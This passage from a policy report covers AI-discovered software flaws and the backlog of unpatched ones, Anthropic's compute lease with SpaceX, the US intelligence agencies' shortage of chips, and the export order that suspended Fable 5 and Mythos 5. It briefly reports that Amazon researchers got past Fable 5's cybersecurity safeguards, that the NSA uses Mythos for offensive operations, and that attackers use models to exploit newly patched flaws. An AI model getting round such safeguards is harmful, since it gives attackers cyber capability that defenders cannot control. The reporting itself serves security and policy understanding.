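| May 22, 2026 | 1,596 | 97 (6 percent) |
| November 2, 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12 percent) |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about 3 repairs a day. The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of unpatched ones also rose, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these have probably been fixed without public notice. In September the security firm VulnCheck compared repairs with everything Anthropic said it had found and got a much lower rate of 0.8 percent, or 202 fixed out of 26,153. That comparison is harsh, since most of the findings were unconfirmed and many were minor, but it shows how many were still awaiting review.

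Companies that own their code have done much better at patching. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox flaws in a single version. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, which then ran on an ordinary public model. These companies have paid engineers and need no outside permission to change their code, so access to a model can quickly make their software safer. The patching bottleneck is therefore mainly a problem for open source, old systems and organisations with few technical staff.

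The argument that wider access would achieve little also suits the developers, because it makes restricting a model seem less harmful. But a bank that has not scanned its software doesn't know what to repair. The same models can also write patches, and many Glasswing members use Mythos Preview for that. Access and repair capacity therefore work best together, and spending money only on credits would add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

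OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to fund repairs to software flaws. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, security researchers check each finding and prepare a fix before contacting the project's maintainer. Over 30 open-source projects had agreed to take part by June. The first five-day effort found hundreds of possible flaws and put dozens of patches into use. Anthropic has created a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate that work.

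A patch protects users only after they install it, and until then its release can make them less safe. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack machines that have not yet installed it. A capable model shortens the time they need. The Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations warned in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

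A water utility is especially exposed because it usually buys its control software and cannot repair the code itself. It depends on the software's maker to find the flaw and release a patch, and on its own few technicians to install the patch without stopping the pumps. Early access to a restricted model helps the maker find and fix the flaw, but for installation the utility needs trained people more than a model.

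## Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by its competitor SpaceX. Elon Musk's rocket company had become a competitor earlier that year by merging with his AI developer xAI, which makes the Grok models. Anthropic needed the chips because its sales had grown much faster than planned. Under the agreement, it was to receive more than 220,000 working GPUs within the month, but SpaceX kept the right to take them back at fairly short notice.

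### A plan for tenfold growth

A developer has to order computing capacity long before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic buys 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It could lose customers to a competitor if it orders too little, and the bill could bankrupt it if it orders too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against ordering too much.

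Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026. At its developer conference in May, Amodei said the company was instead growing at a rate that would make it 80 times as large in a year, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Tenfold annual growth is about 78 percent a quarter, while 80-fold growth means tripling every quarter, so after one quarter at the faster rate Anthropic would have had about 1.7 times as much business as it had prepared for. This roughly fits its annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion by the end of February and more than $30 billion by the time of the conference. Much of the demand came from Claude Code, a programming tool that its average user ran for at least 20 hours a week.

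Anthropic rationed its computing by capping paying subscribers' messages, tightening their limits at busy hours, and restricting how many requests a minute companies with products built on Claude could send. Claude also became less reliable, which The Information attributed to the shortage of servers. Some users had begun moving their work to Codex, OpenAI's competing tool. The shortage worried the White House in April, when it opposed giving more organisations access to Mythos Preview.

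The rationing was partly Anthropic's choice. Tom's Hardware calculated that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. At least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. Moving ten percentage points of the spending from research to customers would have increased the compute available to serve them by over a third. The lease let Anthropic serve customers better without cutting research.

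### From signature to working chips

The companies signed the agreement on May 3, three days before they announced it. Musk wrote at the time that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, so the final negotiations were probably quick. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. If each GPU counts as one H100, the agreement added nearly a fifth to the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

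Anthropic raised its usage limits the same day. It doubled how much subscribers could use Claude Code in any five-hour period and stopped lowering the limit for individual subscribers at busy times. For companies using its Opus models, it raised the input limit from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute for the smallest customers and from 2 million to 10 million for the largest, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center*. Because the limits restrict short bursts of use, and few customers send requests at the maximum rate all day, Anthropic could raise them by much more than it increased its number of chips.

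Anthropic credited the higher limits to other recent deals as well as SpaceX's, and a company that knows more chips will arrive within weeks can run its existing ones closer to full capacity. It is therefore unclear how many Colossus GPUs were already running Claude on May 6, or exactly how long it took to get access.

Two weeks later, Anthropic extended the arrangement to Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre. Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, wrote on May 20 that the company would add GB200s, which are newer Nvidia chips, there throughout June (HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*). SpaceX's final prospectus, the document it gave investors before its June stock-market listing, put the total at about 325,000 GPUs across both sites.

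### Why the handover was fast

SpaceX had already built Colossus 1 and connected it to power, so Anthropic could skip the slowest parts of getting new capacity. SpaceX could also vacate the site. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Musk said he was comfortable leasing it because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

The site was also less useful to SpaceX than its size suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that it contained several types of GPU, which made it poorly suited to training Grok. During training, thousands of chips work in step on one calculation, so the slower ones hold up the rest. Mixed hardware is less of a problem for inference, because each request needs only a small group of chips, and the operator can choose a group of the same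 type. Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had also run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres (Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Anthropic wanted the chips for inference, so it could make better use of them than SpaceX could.

Anthropic's software was also ready, because Claude already ran on Nvidia GPUs, as well as Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Engineers had to set it up at a new site but not adapt it to an unfamiliar chip. A developer whose models ran only on TPUs would have needed much longer to use the same data centre.

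SpaceX also had a reason to decide quickly. It was about to sell shares to the public, and a large paying customer would make its AI business look more valuable.

Anthropic's other big agreements cover far more capacity but could not have relieved the shortage in May. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.)

| Supplier | Capacity | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 only | Over 0.3 gigawatts | Within the month |
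| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | Starting in 2027 |

Large new data centres can take years to build, because they need land, electricity, transformers and cooling equipment as well as chips. A second SpaceX contract, with Google, suggests how much time a finished building saves. On June 5 SpaceX agreed to supply about 110,000 GPUs by September 30, almost four months later. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's analysis, finds that SpaceX would likely have to build at least some of that capacity if Anthropic and Grok were already using most of what it had.

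### Price and length of the agreement

SpaceX disclosed on May 20 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title. Since the final prospectus also states the number of chips, the price per GPU-hour follows:

- 325,000 GPUs running for 720 hours (a 30-day month) provide 234 million GPU-hours.
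- $1.25 billion divided by 234 million is about $5.34 per GPU-hour.

This price is an average over several types of chip. At that price, the 2,000 GPUs in the earlier example of a rated order would cost $7.7 million for 30 days, although a small customer might have to pay more per chip.

Google's contract costs $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.60 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's price. Another price rise like the one in early 2026 would explain only a small part of the gap, so Google is probably getting newer and faster chips.

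Only about six months of the $45 billion agreement were guaranteed, during which Anthropic would pay at most $7.5 billion. SpaceX's first filing allowed either side to leave at 90 days' notice, and an amended version in June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Musk called the agreement a "180-day lease" (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

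The companies then enlarged the arrangement several times. In its prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms running into 2029. The passage, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which is expected in December 2026.

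| | June 2026 terms | October 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | About November 2026 | April 2027 for one, late May or June 2027 for the other |

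The monthly payment is now two and a half times as high, but without a new chip count we cannot tell whether the price per GPU-hour has changed. Anthropic has gained a few more months of certainty, and the notice period is still 90 days.

### Relying on a competitor

The agreement quickly made SpaceX one of Anthropic's main suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX earned about $5 billion from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is probably around half of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter, though the two companies may count costs differently.

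SpaceX, not Anthropic, wanted the short term. Musk wrote on May 28 that if compute became very tight, SpaceX "might need it back". A few days later SpaceX told the US stock-market regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers because of the shortage, or use it for its own models (letter quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). SpaceX therefore has the most reason to leave when compute is scarcest, which is also when Anthropic would struggle most to replace the capacity. Ninety days' notice is short for a company that normally orders capacity more than a year ahead.

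In June the financial data company PitchBook estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The estimate, in *Q2 2026 Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026), covers duplicate capacity, software changes and slower service, and applies only if Anthropic can find other chips. Anthropic has since more than doubled its planned spending with SpaceX, so a move would probably cost more now.

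Anthropic also depends on Musk's goodwill. In February he wrote on X that Anthropic's AI was "misanthropic and evil". By May he had met the company's leaders and decided that Claude would "probably be good", as long as they kept examining themselves critically. He could change his mind again, though SpaceX would be giving up a customer that provides about a third of its revenue.

The lease's duration is already in some doubt. On November 11, a summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts circulated on X, according to which the contract would not run past mid-2027. Neither company confirmed it. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. As of mid-November, there were no reports that either side had given notice.

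Anthropic can count on its other suppliers for longer, but it has less freedom to leave them. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, and it has to pay for the capacity even if demand falls and the chips go unused. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and that about 80 percent of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*). All three companies also compete with Anthropic, as SpaceX does, but SpaceX can end its contract sooner.

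A short lease suits a temporary need, such as a few months of scanning software after a capability shock, but is riskier for a company with permanent customers. Anthropic addresses this risk through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and houses them in data centres that other companies run for it. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains that this separates Anthropic's commitments for buildings from those for hardware. If one of the operators failed or left, Anthropic would still have its chips but would need another data centre to house them.

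### Other companies that could lease out capacity

Few AI developers own enough hardware to lease out a whole data centre. Even Google, the largest owner, rented GPUs from SpaceX a month after Anthropic did, which suggests that it had little to spare. A developer is most likely to have a data centre to spare after its plans change, for example when it moves training to a newer site or its models attract fewer users than expected. Both may have happened at SpaceX, since The Decoder doubts that Grok alone could justify the cost of Colossus 1. An organisation preparing for emergencies cannot rely on another developer having a data centre to spare when it needs help.

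Musk said in May that SpaceX was discussing similar deals with other companies. If it signs them, more buyers will have access to its chips, but less of its capacity will be free in the next shortage.

Neoclouds need less persuading than a rival. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* reports that Anthropic signed a $1.8 billion agreement with the cloud company Akamai in the same month as the SpaceX deal. But the neoclouds would have struggled to match Colossus 1. The market research firm IDC (2026) believes Anthropic chose SpaceX over CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius because it wanted a larger and more concentrated block of chips. Even CoreWeave would have had to commit about a quarter of the GPUs it had at the end of 2025, again counting each GPU as one H100. Some cloud contracts also restrict what the supplier may sell to a developer's competitors.

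A hospital group or water utility that needs a few hundred GPUs is in a much better position than a buyer that needs a whole building, because a neocloud might be able to supply that many between two larger contracts.

### Chip makers' guarantees

A chip maker can also support a data centre financially by promising to pay the rent if the tenant stops paying, or to buy any computing time the operator fails to sell. Lenders are then more willing to finance the building, because they no longer depend only on a young company with uncertain income. The chip maker benefits because it will sell chips to the new data centre.

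Google has promised financial backing for part of Anthropic's future capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes about $15.2 billion of loans for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Google will provide conditional support if Fluidstack, the company renting the data centres, stops paying. Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, helps secure the payments for the hardware. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on new frontier compute, as long as established companies keep taking on some of the risk.

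Nvidia has guaranteed demand for computing capacity as well as rent. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy any CoreWeave capacity that other customers did not take through April 2032. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion.

These guarantees mostly help with future emergencies, because they help finance buildings that take months or years to finish. A promise to buy unsold capacity doesn't help a hospital during a shortage, when all capacity is already sold. The promise could help more if the chip maker kept some of the capacity free or rented it out on interruptible terms. A rent guarantee could help sooner if an operator had a finished building but doubted that a new customer could pay, because it might shorten negotiations by days or weeks. Anthropic and SpaceX instead dealt with the uncertainty by letting either side end the lease early.

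### When a supplier runs out of money

A bankrupt supplier may keep its chips running. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company normally keeps operating while it reorganises its debts, and a running data centre earns money for its creditors. However, the company can ask the court for permission to drop contracts it no longer wants. A tenant renting a building can usually stay for the rest of the lease, but a customer buying computing as a service generally has no such right and can only claim damages, which may be worth little and arrive years later. SpaceX calls its contracts with Anthropic cloud services agreements, so Anthropic would probably be limited to damages if a bankrupt SpaceX dropped them.

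GPU clouds often borrow against their chips, so another risk is that a lender takes possession of the chips and sells them to someone else. Different companies may also own the building, the chips and the business that runs them, so a customer whose supplier is financially sound could still lose service if the landlord or power company stops getting paid.

SpaceX looks far from insolvency. It raised $75 billion when it went public, and its finance chief said in October that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. If rental prices fell, equipment would take longer to pay for itself at every supplier, and the heavily indebted ones would suffer first, but their customers could then find other chips fairly cheaply. Customers would be worse off if their supplier failed during a shortage, for example because it had borrowed too much or finished a building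 late.

A customer can reduce this risk before signing by asking for the right to pay the landlord and the power company directly if the operator fails, and to bring in another company to run the site. The lenders must also agree, since they may have a claim on the same chips. Google's support for Fluidstack's rent offers some of the same protection, but it is mainly meant to repay the lenders and does not by itself guarantee that Anthropic can keep using the building.

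## The chip shortage at US intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. They lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and data centres with the electricity and liquid cooling they need. The White House approved a request to Congress for $9 billion, moved $800 million from existing budgets, and let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos, which also runs on older chips. The permission to use Mythos took effect at once, but by early December there was no public sign that Congress had approved the $9 billion.

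The shortage became public on May 22, when The New York Times reported it, citing current and former officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same article as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The White House refused to discuss the shortage and called the claims unverified. But two months later, a House committee voted for much more spending on frontier models for the intelligence agencies, which suggests that the problem was real.

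### Why the agencies could not rent the chips

A classified network runs on separately secured hardware with no connection to the public internet, so an analyst using one cannot query a model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's own servers. Technicians have to load a copy of the model onto machines inside the network, and those machines need suitable chips.

The agencies run most of their classified AI on networks that AWS operates for them. In earlier years, the agencies had not budgeted enough to prepare facilities for the current generation of chips. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell combines a general-purpose processor with Blackwell AI chips, and it needs so much power and cooling that operators usually can't install it in halls built for older machines. The newest versions of ChatGPT required Grace Blackwell, so the agencies could not run them on any number of older chips.

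That same week, Anthropic was preparing to add Grace Blackwell chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre throughout June. The agencies could not lease a commercial building in the same way, because classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary ones and follow stricter security rules. Companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre into a classified one. This isolation also prevents the agencies from moving their work to undamaged regions, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf did. A rated order under the Defense Production Act could have put the agencies ahead of other chip buyers, but they would still have had nowhere to install the chips.

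Some work could move to unclassified networks, which use the same internet and commercial data centres as everyone else. Former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. For example, the agencies use AI to find important messages that analysts missed in intercepted communications, which requires giving the model the intercepts. Even a question with no secret documents attached can reveal what an agency is looking for.

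Earlier in May, the Pentagon had reached agreements with several large technology companies to expand the use of their AI on classified networks, but OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA. The agency therefore needed a separate agreement with OpenAI, as well as new hardware, before it could use ChatGPT for secret work.

### New money, old money and permission

| Response | What it could provide | Speed |
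|---|---|---|
| Permission to keep using Mythos | An advanced model that runs on older chips | Immediate, because the NSA already had the model |
| $800 million from existing budgets | Some extra computing capacity | No new spending law needed, but delivery dates are unknown |
| $9 billion request | Grace Blackwell chips and the facilities to run them | A vote in Congress, then construction |

The $9 billion would pay for a large installation. If half of it went on chips and half on buildings, power and cooling, the agencies could buy 112,500 to 150,000 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each. That is at least half as many as Anthropic leased at Colossus 1. The split is invented because the request is secret. With the same split, the $800 million would buy 10,000 to 13,000 chips.

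Even with funding, the agencies would face a significant delay while AWS and other providers built the data centres. In June the president told national security agencies to move faster on AI and form deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Such an instruction can shorten negotiations, but it can't speed up the construction of data centres.

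The White House had also planned an order in May to formalise how developers share models with the government before release. It cancelled the signing hours beforehand because the president disliked parts of the text. Early sharing would give agencies more time to test a model, but those without suitable chips could test it only on unclassified networks.

### The NSA's contract for Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview within 12 days of its announcement, despite the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic. On April 17, Dario Amodei had met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss the government's use of the model. By May 22, Wiles had authorised the NSA to continue using the model.

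Mythos runs more efficiently on Grace Blackwell but can also run on the previous generation of chips, so the NSA did not have to wait for construction. Models are much more useful in an emergency if their developer keeps them compatible with older hardware, even if each request takes more computing.

In May the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it left out the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and included an exception to keep the model from being used on Americans' data. The intelligence agencies could easily accept that limit because the law already bars the NSA and CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad. The White House wanted other companies to sign similar contracts, and intelligence officials hoped this one would lead to an agreement with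 OpenAI.

The limit on Americans' data does not rule out attacks on foreign networks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations and could use it to break into networks in China or Iran.

In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

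The red teams' work had apparently gone well. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the director was describing a controlled test of internal networks.

### What Congress has decided

For the intelligence agencies, Congress normally passes an authorisation act, which sets policy and approves programmes, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. Committees in both chambers have approved authorisation bills for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, but neither bill shows whether it covers the $9 billion.

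The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill 14 to 3 on May 20, two days before the shortage became public. The funding amounts are in a classified annex, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On July 20 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that its version would significantly increase funding for "expanded access and use of frontier AI models". The public text contains no further details of this funding, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

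The budget for fiscal year 2026 shows no sign of the request either. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which covers most civilian intelligence work and the NSA, so an extra $9 billion would have been more than a tenth of the total. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports that the appropriation was $3.8 billion less than the agencies had asked for. The 2026 announcement, unlike those for the two previous years, did not mention supplemental funding. Congress could have put some of the money into the separate military intelligence budget, but probably not the full $9 billion, because that budget grew by only about $3 billion.

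Much of the intelligence budget passes through the defence appropriations bill, which is in trouble. The administration put $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure into a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The $46 billion probably includes the $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal", a Pentagon plan for secure data centres and AI supercomputers described in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

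Senate appropriators have saved part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defence bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the programmes that benefit, but does not mention the AI infrastructure. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole year on stopgap funding. Stopgap laws generally continue existing programmes and do not allow new ones, so a large new chip purchase could be delayed until late 2027.

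No public record shows how many Grace Blackwell chips now run on classified networks or what the $800 million has bought. Because these networks are secret, the lack of a record is only weak evidence that no chips have arrived. In 2025, Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud, and it may have installed some of the chips at its own expense, expecting the agencies to rent them.

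### OpenAI's case for "strategic compute"

Four days after the shortage became public, Lehane wrote to the leaders of Congress on behalf of OpenAI, citing the Times article as evidence of urgency. He argued that a single round of funding would not be enough, because models improve within months while new hardware takes much longer to install. An agency that orders chips only after a new model appears could still be preparing for it when the next one arrives. Lehane therefore wants the government to secure a dedicated supply in advance.

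Lehane's example is Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that was already in place when OpenAI's o3 became available. The laboratory, which helps maintain US nuclear weapons, announced in August 2025 that it had put frontier models on the machine. He calls Venado an exception and accuses the federal government of underinvesting in similar capacity.

Venado supports his argument about timing, but it also shows how quickly a reserve becomes outdated. It uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, the generation before Grace Blackwell. If the newest versions of ChatGPT cannot run on the intelligence agencies' older chips, they probably cannot run properly on Venado either. Venado is also in use for research, not held in reserve for a crisis.

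The shortage gave OpenAI a commercial interest in the proposal, because the agencies could not run its newest models but could run Anthropic's model on the chips they had. The letter also promotes OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes. Officials had described the shortage before Lehane wrote, so OpenAI's interest is not a reason to doubt that it exists. But it is a reason for the government to make sure that any reserve can run models from several developers, including open-weight ones. Agencies can also lose a model for reasons unrelated to hardware, as the NSA's red teams did with Mythos in June.

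Lehane leaves the size, cost and management of the reserve to Congress and the administration. The 2021 blueprint for a national computing reserve was more specific about cost and management.

### Why chips are unlike oil

Lehane acknowledges that the comparison with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve is imperfect. It works best as an argument about who should pay. Cloud companies have little reason to build secure data centres for agencies that may never rent them, just as oil companies have little reason to store oil for a national emergency, so the government has to pay if it wants either one.

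Unlike oil, computing time cannot be saved for later. The oil reserve can release several years' savings in a few weeks, but a reserve of 100,000 chips provides 100,000 chip-hours in each hour of a crisis, whether the chips have been idle for a day or for three years. If the chips stand idle for a year, the government forgoes 876 million chip-hours, worth about $4.7 billion at the average price in Anthropic's original SpaceX lease.

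Ageing adds a second cost, because Nvidia usually releases a new AI chip every year. If the government replaced a fifth of its 100,000 chips annually, at $30,000 to $40,000 each, it would spend $600 million to $800 million a year on chips alone. A new model that needed the latest generation could still use at most a fifth of the reserve. Replacing every chip each year would solve that problem but cost $3 billion to $4 billion annually.

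The government could avoid much of this expense by keeping buildings ready instead of chips. Secured halls with spare electricity and liquid cooling age more slowly than chips, and they were part of what the agencies lacked in May. CoreWeave can install chips in a finished, powered building in weeks. Classified installation would take longer because of the security checks, but still far less time than construction. The agencies would also need a contract or a rated order that gave them the newest chips ahead of other buyers. The halls would need far more electrical capacity than current chips use, because future chips may need even more power.

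The intelligence agencies probably have enough work that can stop at short notice, such as searching old intercepts, to keep any reserved chips busy.

### Finding people who can work on secret systems

A classified installation also needs staff with security clearances who understand the model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use. That may be enough for one agency, but a capability shock could create the same need at many agencies in the same week.

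The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* examines how the US government could bring in outside experts for a short time during an AI crisis. Most of these experts work for companies, universities and research organisations, while the government's own teams are small and overstretched. Employing hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive salaries would cost too much, and people outside government are more likely to know the latest systems. The report finds three promising but limited ways to bring them in temporarily.

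| Hiring route | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the home organisation can share the cost | For-profit companies cannot take part |
| Expert or consultant appointments | The government can hire people from companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointments | The person can do a wider range of work | No cost-sharing, so the drop in pay can be steep |

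Even these expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months more, and a Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence can take from six months to over a year. If hiring took four months and the clearance eight, an expert would start work after 12 months with the steps in sequence, or after eight with both running at once. Anthropic expected to have all of Colossus 1 within a month, so for classified systems, getting cleared experts can take longer than getting chips.

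The clearance figures may be somewhat out of date. In August the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that new staff were getting clearances faster, but it shared the concern of Congress's audit office that the government's data on clearances are unreliable.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy identifies other difficulties besides speed. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and so cannot get the clearances. The rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage others. Employees of AI companies often hold shares or stock options, which can create a conflict of interest, and few would sell them for a job lasting a few months. Their employers may also refuse to release them, because a crisis makes their skills more valuable to the company.

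The institute makes six proposals:

- Each agency should list the AI security experts it already has, along with their clearances.
- The government should create a national AI reserve corps of vetted, cleared specialists who train together and can be called up like military reservists.
- Agencies should make more use of contracts signed in advance, including "zero-hour" agreements that keep experts on retainer.
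- The government should create a special hiring route for AI security experts, or Congress should open the personnel exchanges to companies.
- Agencies should prepare a faster clearance process for crises, with more use of interim clearances and more consistent rules on drug use.
- Agencies should have recruiters who can judge technical skill.

The institute thinks only the reserve corps might be enough by itself. The corps would still depend on employers letting their staff serve, and a member from OpenAI or Anthropic might have to advise the government about their employer's model. Contracts signed in advance would be an easier place to start, because agencies already have agreements with many of the relevant organisations and could add crisis clauses to future ones.

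The Senate Intelligence Committee supports giving leading AI vendors and researchers faster clearances or "one-time read-ins", which let a person see particular secrets without full clearance. The main aim of the proposal is to share information about foreign threats, but the same procedure could help in a staffing emergency. The committee also wants an annual count of interim clearances and the reasons for them. Its bill would create a fellowship for intelligence employees to work at technology companies and then return to their agencies. These employees would normally have clearances already, so an agency could assign them to work on a new model without waiting months for approval.

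## The export-control order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. A group of approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

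Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was only for members of Project Glasswing. Customers had accounts and contracts, and Glasswing members had also passed Anthropic's checks. They all lost access in June because the government withdrew permission, not because chips failed or capacity ran out.

### Nine hours to switch off, eighteen days to restore

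The dispute began at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that on June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised this on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

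| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success |
| June 12, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose Fable 5 |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington |
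| June 26 | The department approves Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

A source at Anthropic told Axios about the 90-minute deadline and said the caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order.

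The order took effect immediately, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. It covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), citing a US official, reports that Dario Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, the government used an order about foreigners to withdraw the models from Americans too.

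### How dangerous was the flaw?

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, argued that the bypass could give users a working cyber weapon. He said officials acted only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or pull the model. An administration official told Axios that other developers' models did not count as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

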